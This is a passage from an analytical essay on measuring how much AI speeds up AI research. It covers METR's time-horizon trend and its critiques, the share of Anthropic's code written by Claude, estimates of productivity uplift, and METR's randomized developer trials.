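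A common milestone is a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach it in a little over nine months, around late summer 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take 18 months, until about spring 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to the same milestone and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. A year of work is 3.6 doublings beyond a month, or about 13 more months at the faster rate.

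Errors in the starting point have a surprisingly small effect on this kind of calculation. If the true horizon today were 13.5 hours instead of 27, reaching a month of work would take one more doubling, or 3.6 more months. A stricter standard of success adds more time. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the best models now have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, and they would reach a month in about 18 months at the new rate.

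The growth rate matters more, but it can't be determined from past data. METR defends its exponential trend because, for models released up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and METR saw no sign of a slowdown. But in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models to the later data and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

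That disagreement matters less for the next year than for the years after it. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach month-long tasks in about eight months instead of nine and a half. Ten doublings, which would bring models to tasks of about 14 working years, would take 36 months at a steady rate but 21 if the doublings kept shortening. A slowdown is just as consistent with the data. If the recent pace reflects a one-time gain from scaling up reinforcement learning, as Ord argued, the doubling time could lengthen again before models reach month-long tasks.

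METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Much of the build and run phases of research looks like this, so a model with a month-long horizon could plausibly take a specified experiment from plan to finished result by itself.

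A research team might not need a model with a month-long horizon. If a lead researcher can divide a month's project into day-long pieces with clear goals, models with a horizon of 27 hours can already do many of them. The researcher still has to divide the project and decide what to change when a piece fails, which takes research judgment that time horizons don't measure. Depending on how well projects divide, models could therefore automate much of the research before they reach a month-long horizon, or reach it and still be far from automating all of it.

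### How far the numbers move under reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's published results from individual runs, covering 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty.

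Their curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes people 30 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes people three. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. When they tested the new curves on results they had held back, the curves did better than the old ones on all 12 of their measures.

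This is a flaw in the chart, but it mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's general ability on the tasks, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart seems to track the models' overall ability on its tasks well, even where the conversion into human hours is inaccurate.

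The greater concern for forecasts is tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between human time and difficulty need not stay the same for these tasks. If difficulty stopped rising between 30 and 300 hours, a small improvement could take models from a few days' work to nearly two months'. If difficulty rose more steeply, horizons could stall while models kept getting better. Extrapolating the doubling time to month-long tasks assumes that neither happens.

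In March 2026, METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, reviewed its own weak points after finding a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a quarter. It thought the biggest source of uncertainty was the small number of tasks, which often leaves a factor of two in either direction. Changes to the analysis also moved the results:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
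|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Drop the tasks METR has made public | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | METR |
| Treat tasks above 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | Down 10–15% for recent models | METR |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Down by perhaps 30% for the best models, with a range from 0% to 60% | METR |

A model's measured time horizon can fall when it does better on short tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The formula can fit a few failures on easy tasks only by flattening the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

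Without the public tasks, the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven, which could suggest that the model had seen those tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thought the more likely explanation was that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at a handful of optimization tasks among them, and that a few tasks can have a large effect. Either way, the published figure for the strongest model at the time depended heavily on five tasks in one group.

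Noise in the estimates of how long tasks take humans pushes the top results up. About 80% of individual human attempts came within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of the true time, and about 80% of expert estimates came within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include many whose times METR overestimated, because an overestimate can itself put a task among the longest.

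In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty about how long tasks take people when estimating AI time horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because METR times only the people who finish, and those who gave up would probably have taken longer.

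But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One would expect this if most errors affect all the models by a similar factor, which raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. So "27 hours" could easily be off by a factor of two, but the growth rate is much better established. A factor of two is about four months of growth at the current rate, so the finding favors the forecasters more than their critics.

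ErnestScribbler could not test one exception, the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, those tasks would appear to take less time than a typical professional would need. Horizons at the top of the chart would be too low, and growth would have been even faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

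In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues more broadly that the tasks are unrealistic, so progress on them is a poor guide to whether AI can replace skilled workers. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions and an automatic score, which makes them much cleaner than most work. Models have also done noticeably worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on the automatic score.

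The human times have a similar weakness. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project is much faster. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

If that gap held for long tasks, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take an experienced member of the team 1.5 to 5.5 hours. Lab researchers are experienced members of their teams, so their hours are the relevant measure for automating AI research. Closing the gap would take 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings. At the current rate, AI would then be about 18 to 25 months away from completing tasks that take an experienced team member a month, instead of nine months away. This is a rough estimate from a small set of tasks, and a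 lab could narrow the gap by giving its models the records that its staff learn from.

The usual reply to doubts about these measurements is that the task lengths may be wrong but the trend is right. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 factors that make real work messy, such as novelty and limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the length of task that models could complete differed greatly between fields.

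In a comment published by Transformer, Witkin argued that the tests from other fields share METR's problems: many of their task times are annotators' guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and labs train their models heavily for all of these tests. If the measures all err in the same way, their agreement is weak support. This is a fair objection to the cross-field comparison, but less so to the finding on messy tasks, which came from comparing tasks within METR's own set.

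Kwa and colleagues said their checks could detect only large differences in trend, and might miss a slower trend on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. Evidence from labs' own work would be a better test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter.

The measure also doesn't work for every kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little connection between human time and AI success on video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found little connection across a broad range of paid work. Where long tasks are no harder for AI than short ones, the length of task a model can complete has no clear meaning. The connection is strong on METR's software tasks, which is one reason to trust the horizon as a measure of software work and to be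 careful about applying it to other work.

Some critics think the chart understates progress. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* objects to requiring the same success rate at every task length, since people also fail more often as tasks get harder. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at METR's main set of software tasks. A model that succeeded on 40% of tasks that defeat most professionals would be doing well, but those tasks would count against its 50% horizon. The post favors comparing models with people's own success rates, and estimated that models would match people on these tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 if compared with stronger people.

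The horizon in the title, about 840,000 years, shows how unreliable a comparison with people can be when it extends beyond the available data. The idea of comparing models with people is still sound, because the fixed 50% success rate is a convention chosen for convenience, and a lab deciding whether to use a model would want to know how it compares with the person who would otherwise do the work.

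Neither kind of horizon measures how much AI speeds up a lab's work. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limits of the measure that to calculate the speedup, one would need to know how long people take on tasks of each length with help from a model of a given horizon. Estimating this would require much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a day might save a researcher most of a day or use up an afternoon in checking, depending on how easily the researcher can spot a failure.

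### The cost of longer tasks

Measuring horizons of a month or more will be expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new tasks lasting 40 hours would take 4,000 hours of skilled work, compared with about 2,500 hours for all the attempts in the 2025 study. At $200 an hour, the 4,000 hours would cost $800,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Many attempts would also fail, so METR would need to pay for extra attempts to get two usable times per task.

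The alternative is to estimate the times, as METR already does for some tasks, but estimates are noisier and tend to overstate the longest times. Models are also improving faster than anyone can build tests. If a set of tasks took a year to design and time, horizons doubling every 3.6 months would grow tenfold in that year, and a test that was hard enough at the start could be nearly useless by the time it was finished.

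Outsiders can check part of METR's work. METR has released data on more than 60,000 runs, though its two releases overlap. Several groups have recomputed its curves from these data, and their results give good reason to trust METR's arithmetic on the growth rate. But METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that models can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't rerun most of the tests, try them on new people, or judge for themselves how closely the tasks resemble the work of an AI lab.

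## The share of lab code written by AI

METR's tasks are only a proxy for the work of an AI lab. The labs can also measure AI's contribution to the work itself, and since 2024 their leaders have often quoted the share of their code that AI writes. This code is part of the engineers' actual work, not an artificial exercise. But the share depends heavily on which code a company counts, and even when it is high, output may have risen hugely or not at all.

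### How a company decides that AI wrote a line

Programmers usually work on their own copy of a company's code. When a change is ready, they submit a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared copy, or codebase. A colleague or automated reviewer checks it, and someone then merges it. The software that manages the codebase records every merged line and who submitted it, but the submitter may have typed the line or asked a model for it.

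To tell the difference, the company needs a record of what the model did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically records whether a session added or deleted lines, according to Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions. A company can compare records like these with the lines that reach its codebase. An editor that suggests how to finish a line of code can also record which suggestions the programmer accepted. Neither record exists when someone pastes code from a chat window into a file.

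Some lines are hard to attribute to AI or to a person even with good records. If Claude writes 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 30 of them before merging, the company could reasonably credit Claude with 100 lines or with 70. Other lines come from ordinary programs that generate code. One participant in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* wanted to exclude these lines from any count, because a short script can produce an enormous number of them.

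The company also has to choose which code to count. Much of the code a lab's programmers produce, such as a script run once to reformat a file or the code for a failed experiment, never enters the codebase. Suppose that in one week a lab merges 10,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and its staff also use 40,000 lines of one-off scripts, all written by AI. AI's share is then 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code.

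Anthropic's essay of June 2026 reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code. News outlets used different figures in their headlines about the essay. The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

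The footnote also gives two reasons why 80% is probably too low for merged code. Anthropic's system for attributing lines has gaps, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code that no person wrote.

### From a quarter to more than 90%

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's share started lower and rose faster. Its most recent figure comes from *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, which put Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Companies are liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus, which makes the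 figure more trustworthy than a remark on stage.

| Period | Company | AI's share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | More than 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged into production code and attributable to Claude |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | 90% or more | Leaders' estimate, including scripts and experimental code |
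| September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 90% | "Code contributions" |

Google's large lead over Anthropic in the table at the start of 2025 probably reflects a difference in what the two companies were counting. Pichai's figure was for code that AI had generated and engineers had accepted, whereas Anthropic's staff were still copying snippets out of chatbots, which would be hard to attribute afterwards. The step from 80% to 90% during 2026 may also reflect a difference in counting, since "contributions" could mean lines or whole changes. The figures are therefore close to useless for comparing companies, but Anthropic's own rise from a few percent to more than 80% is too large for a change of definition to explain.

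OpenAI's numbers are harder to fit into this series. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic and an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said AI was writing all of their code. This is good evidence that some insiders had stopped writing code by hand, but enthusiasts are the most likely to say so, and their habits don't give a company-wide share. OpenAI's own September figure, three days of agent work for each day of human work, is a ratio of time, which can't be converted to a share of code without knowing how much code the agents produce in a day.

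### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei discussed when AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". Amodei added that AI "may" be writing nearly all code within a year, though programmers would still have to specify the overall design. The word "may" makes the second prediction much weaker than the first, but people often leave it out when quoting the prediction.

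Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, the forecast failed badly. Six months later The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but these estimates are so far below the forecast that better data would hardly change the grade. In June 2026, The Next Web put Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at 4.5%. A commit is a saved set of changes that may contain one line or thousands, and other companies' agents make commits too, so 4.5% is not the share of code that AI wrote. It does suggest that AI wrote a much smaller share of code in ordinary programming than in AI labs.

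*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tested Amodei's forecast under the reading most favorable to him, that it was about Anthropic. It counted code that staff commit to the company's shared repositories, including code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. It left out one-off scripts and the code and synthetic data that models produce during their own training.

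On that definition, Redwood estimated AI's share at about 50%, with a minority of teams near 90%. If every script that was at all useful also counted, the share was probably closer to 90%. Redwood had no access to Anthropic's records and based its estimate on public remarks by Amodei and private conversations with employees.

Amodei had described the result differently, saying in September 2025 that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff repeated the number, Amodei said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first, stronger claim. Redwood concluded that offhand statements about such numbers deserve little trust, and asked Anthropic to publish a figure and state exactly what it covered.

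The June 2026 footnote largely met that request, and later figures make the forecast easier to judge. Anthropic's official count was "more than 80%" in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, and had passed 90% by September, after 18 months. The forecast therefore came true at Anthropic, but it took roughly two to three times as long as Amodei's outer limit of six months. Redwood's estimate of nine to 15 months in total was closer, though slightly too short. On the broad count that includes scripts, Amodei may have been nearly right at the time.

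Amodei's March 2025 forecast was more accurate than the mockery of late 2025 suggested. It was wrong about the date by about a year, but right about a change that many programmers considered absurd. However, the share of code written by AI is a loose measure. In October 2025, one could defend either 50% or 90% for the same company in the same week, and whether the forecast had come true depended on which figure was used.

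### Why a share doesn't give a speed

Redwood also guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really did write 90% of the code. A 90% share would mean ten times the output only if engineers still typed as many lines themselves as before.

Suppose a team wrote 100 lines a day before it had AI. Each row below describes the same team later, with AI writing 90% of its code.

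| Lines people write | Lines AI writes | Total | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | Ten times as much |
| 50 | 450 | 500 | Five times as much |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | No change |
| 5 | 45 | 50 | Half as much |

In general, if people now write h times as many lines as they used to, and AI's share is s, the total is h / (1 − s) times the old total. The share determines only the denominator, so the total also depends on h. In the third row, AI types 90% of the code that engineers would otherwise have typed themselves, and the company ends up with the same code. The share would be 90% whether the engineers saved time or spent all of it instructing the AI and checking its work.

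The formula also shows why the share becomes less useful as it approaches 100%. If people keep writing the same number of lines, going from 50% to 90% multiplies the total number of lines by five, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten, though the second change looks small on a chart that ends at 100%.

### Lines per engineer

A lab can reduce this uncertainty by also reporting how much code each engineer produces, as Anthropic did in June when it reported an eightfold rise. The essay gives two baselines for that rise, 2021–2025 in its introduction and 2024 in its body. The 2024 baseline is the better one, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began climbing in 2025. The choice makes only a modest difference. Output in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level, and even if it had been that high all year, using the 2021–2025 average would turn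 the eightfold rise into about a sixfold one.

The table uses the old, flat level as its baseline. The figures up to June come from a July note by METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) on Anthropic's chart, and the last figure comes from the prospectus, as Europa Press reported it.

| Quarter | Code per person per day, compared with the old level |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times |
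| April–June 2026 | 8 times |
| July–September 2026 | More than 45 times |

Output per person had grown by about 40% in the spring, then grew more than fivefold over the summer. Some of this last jump may come from a change in how output was counted. Kwa notes that the June chart divided by "active contributors", meaning anyone who had submitted code in the previous twelve months, while the prospectus divided by the number of engineers. If salespeople who write some code are left out of the divisor but their code stays in the total, the figure rises without anyone doing more. But this would explain the whole jump only if engineers were fewer than one in five of the contributors, which seems unlikely. A few engineers who run large teams of agents could also have raised the average much more than the typical engineer's output.

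If output per engineer was 45 times the 2024 level, the 10% that did not come from Claude was four and a half times everything an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers were surely not typing four times as much code, and one Anthropic employee had said in the spring that they had not written any for about five months. Most of the remainder is therefore probably automatic output or Claude's own work that the company failed to attribute, unless the 90% counts changes instead of lines. If engineers still typed half as much as in 2024, they would have written about 1% of the lines. "More than 90%" is then a floor well below the true figure, and readers will learn very little from further rises in it.

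Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise overstates the gain in productivity, partly because models can be wordy. Kwa analyzed an early-2025 METR trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on programming tasks, and found that changes developers made with AI were 1.22 to 2.57 times as long as those made without it. The central estimate, 1.83, would cut the eightfold rise to about 4.4. The interval is wide, the trial data came from ten developers, and the models were much older. Kwa also doubts that wordiness explains the growth during 2026, because AI was already writing most of the code by the time output reached 2.5 times the old level.

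Anthropic's commits per engineer had risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of an internal study, while lines of code per engineer rose about 18-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the summer of 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but the average commit seems to have become around three times as long. This could be because of padding or because agents were taking on larger pieces of work at once, and the totals alone can't show which.

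Another reason for caution is that people use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such code works, but it may be worth little. Some of the extra work is more valuable. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes didn't save four years of engineering, but they still had value.

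The internal study is the best evidence on whether the extra code is bad. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to the Korean summary, the study compared 192 engineers who had taken up agents with 74 who had not, and staff deleted or reversed agents' code about as often as people's. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption was not random. An engineer might switch to agents just when a project needs a lot of new code, and the study would then attribute to agents a rise that would have happened anyway. The similar deletion rates suggest that agents' code doesn't have more outright mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that the code is needed, because staff have little reason to remove an unnecessary diagram tool that does no harm.

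### More code and more finished work

Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which matters because a measure can become less reliable once it is a target. Suppose a firm did order its developers to double their output with AI. Merged changes per person then doubled, and the share of those changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

That would be good evidence that AI can increase the number of changes without filling the codebase with errors. It would be weaker evidence of useful output, because a developer told to double the number of changes can split one change into two, and the halves would be no more likely to fail than the original.

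Comparing activity with finished products would avoid that problem. If a company's coding activity tripled while its software releases rose 50%, each release would take twice as much coding activity. The extra activity might have gone into larger or better releases, and growing demand for them would be some evidence of that.

A lab's experimental code has no customers, so its closest equivalent to a release is a finished experiment with a clear result. To get that result, someone still has to review the code, find chips to run it and interpret the output. Anthropic has reported that human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

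## From more code to faster research

Code review is one of several steps between writing a program and learning something from an experiment. When AI speeds up only some of these steps, the others come to take up most of the time. In its June essay, Anthropic linked its backlog of code reviews to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The essay also described far more new ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

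### Amdahl's law

For a team, as for a program, the formula is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 16 weeks, eight for coding and eight for everything else, so p is 0.5. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the project takes nine weeks, one for coding and eight for the rest, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take eight weeks, so faster coding alone can never make it more than twice as fast.

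| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole project, if that share goes 8 times faster | Whole project, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 times faster | 1.33 times faster |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.33 | 5 |
| 95% | 5.93 | 20 |

The labs' coding figures mostly concern s, but p soon matters more. In the example, coding now takes one week of the nine. Doubling its speed again would save half a week, while making the other work 1.3 times faster would save nearly two weeks. Estimates of p are rough. Thomas Kwa uses one half, about the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Anthropic's view that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work would put p above 90%, but only once AI does everything else, including interpreting results.

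### Replacing slow work with cheap code

People change how they work when one kind of work becomes much faster, but Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work. A researcher with five ideas for an experiment might once have spent days deciding which to build. With a coding agent, the researcher can build all five, try them on small models and keep the best. Code then replaces some of the thinking, so the time needed for thinking slows research a little less.

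Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, code and other work are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At higher values, more of one can make up for less of the other. At one, research output follows the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, in which each extra line of code adds less than the one before but always adds something.

Kwa used this approach to estimate Anthropic's uplift, meaning how many times more a person or team gets done with AI than without it, from the eightfold rise in code per person. With an elasticity of one, the result is simple:

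uplift = M^β

M is how many times more code people produce, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 for coding that is eight times faster. The uplift here is higher because staff use the extra code to replace some of their other work.

Kwa argues against the strict bottleneck by supposing that every finished piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, people could at most double their other work, so they would need only twice as much code as before. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much, so either they can use the extra code or they are wasting much of it.

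The choice of elasticity makes surprisingly little difference to the estimate:

| Elasticity | Coding speedup implied by 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If other work is hard to replace, people move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding far faster for code output to rise eightfold. If other work is easy to replace, people spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the same output. These two effects almost cancel, but only because 8 is close to e squared (about 7.4), where the estimate is least sensitive to how easily other work can be replaced.

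They no longer cancel at the level Anthropic reported for the summer of 2026, more than 45 times the old output per engineer. The same equations give an uplift of 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 with an elasticity of one, and 12 with an elasticity of two. The lowest of these would require coding to have become about 550 times faster, which is hard to believe. Kwa's method is therefore much less informative at this level of code output. Kwa suggests narrowing the range by measuring how Anthropic's staff divide their time, because the estimate would be very different if they code for 17% of the week than if they code for 83% of it.

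The equations also treat every line as equally useful. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code much more than high-stakes code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. Also adjusting for wordy code, by the rough factor of 1.83 from METR's trial, lowered it to between 1.8 and 2.1. Less generous assumptions are easy to defend. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of the rest has almost no value, the eightfold rise in code is a 2.7-fold rise in useful code, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

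People also don't always spend their time where it helps research most. Some write more code because writing it has become fun, as Kwa concedes, and some of the code that Anthropic merges goes into products. But the estimate counts only AI's speedup of coding. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, 2.8 would become 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5, with uplift probably above two, and noted that others at METR disagreed. About 2.5 is a reasonable central guess for the spring of 2026, but "probably above two" seems too confident because a modest amount of low-value code is enough to push the figure below two.

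### What the staff reported

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people from across its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, which they then had internally, with what they would produce without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In the document that accompanied the model's release in April, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of about four as well and said that answers varied widely.

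Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It warned that many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, though it found the overall claim plausible. METR (2026) described the exercise as a poll on Slack, the workplace chat service. Anthropic's earlier polls, published with its models, had fewer than 20 respondents, so this one was fairly large by comparison.

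The phrase "would have been working on regardless" matters because AI changes what people choose to work on. Suppose a researcher using AI spends eight hours on analysis that would have taken 12 by hand, and two hours on an interactive chart that would have taken 28. The work would have taken 40 hours without AI, so the researcher did it four times as fast. But nobody would have spent 28 hours on the chart. If it is worth about as much as three hours of ordinary analysis, the researcher produced 15 hours' worth of value in ten, or 1.5 times as much as without AI. METR guessed that people answering Anthropic's polls tended to think of all the work they had done with AI, including work like the chart.

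Between February and April 2026, METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked about speed and value separately. Respondents reported a median gain of three times in speed and between 1.4 and two times in value, depending on how METR asked the question. On one version of the value question, they estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and two times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

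These answers are only opinions. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and it found many of the other respondents through its own contacts. Seven respondents claimed gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group. It leaned weakly towards thinking this was because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in the past.

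People also tend to overestimate a new model at first. In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff made several claims that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had investigated only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed. Still, these cases suggest that the fourfold figure is better evidence about building and running experiments than about coming up with ideas.

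### Timing developers with and without AI

The main reason to distrust such estimates is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on projects they already contributed to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

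Each developer supplied a list of real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When they could use AI, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For all tasks, developers reported how long the work took, including changes after review, and they usually recorded their screens. Because the list of tasks was fixed before the coin flip, nobody could look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a task in two.

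Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts whom METR asked for forecasts were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues measured the slowdown with early-2025 tools, among people who knew their code extremely well, only 44% of whom had used Cursor before. They did not claim that it held elsewhere or would last. But their finding that competent people misjudged their own working time, and got even the direction of the change wrong, does carry over. The participants believed they were 1.25 times as fast when they were 0.84 times as fast, an error of a factor of 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 would give about 2.7, but there is little reason to expect the same size of error from people who have used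 agents every day for a year.

From August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, using more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers, with a plausible range from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers it estimated a 4% cut, with a range from 15% less time to 9% more, so both ranges include zero.

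METR doesn't trust these figures much and thinks the true gains were larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do about half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. One participant did not complete any of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI.

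Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the reluctance. The time measurements had also become unreliable, because some developers worked on another task while an agent ran. An agent may run for an hour and need only a few minutes of a person's attention, and the developers found it hard to say how long such a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the tasks that METR did observe, estimated a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These are all far below a factor of four, but no reanalysis can recover the 20-hour tasks that developers kept out of the trial. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged overall that newer models did bring a material speedup, but that this kind of trial could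 no longer measure it.

The other designs METR is considering also have problems. It could assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout, which would stop them from picking their tasks, but even fewer people would agree to give up AI entirely. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people, but METR would learn little about long projects from them. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of salary to keep the tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, and suggested taking away some respondents' access to AI for a month to see how much they would really demand in return. A lab could learn a lot from running a month-long experiment of this kind on its own researchers, but it would lose much of their work during it.

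### From faster staff to faster progress

Even if researchers worked four times as fast, AI would not improve four times as fast, because testing an idea takes chips as well as people. Faster researchers can choose better experiments, catch bugs before a long run starts, and rewrite the training code so that the same chips do more, but each extra hour of staff time helps less than the one before.

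In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the fourfold uplift in its poll made overall progress less than twice as fast. It said that doubling the pace this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than it was seeing, or about 40 times. The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a doubling of the pace due to AI among its conditions for deciding when automated research has become a serious risk. Anthropic did not publish the calculation.

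Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the same month, set out a calculation that leads to a much lower threshold. It uses this formula for the pace of research:

pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

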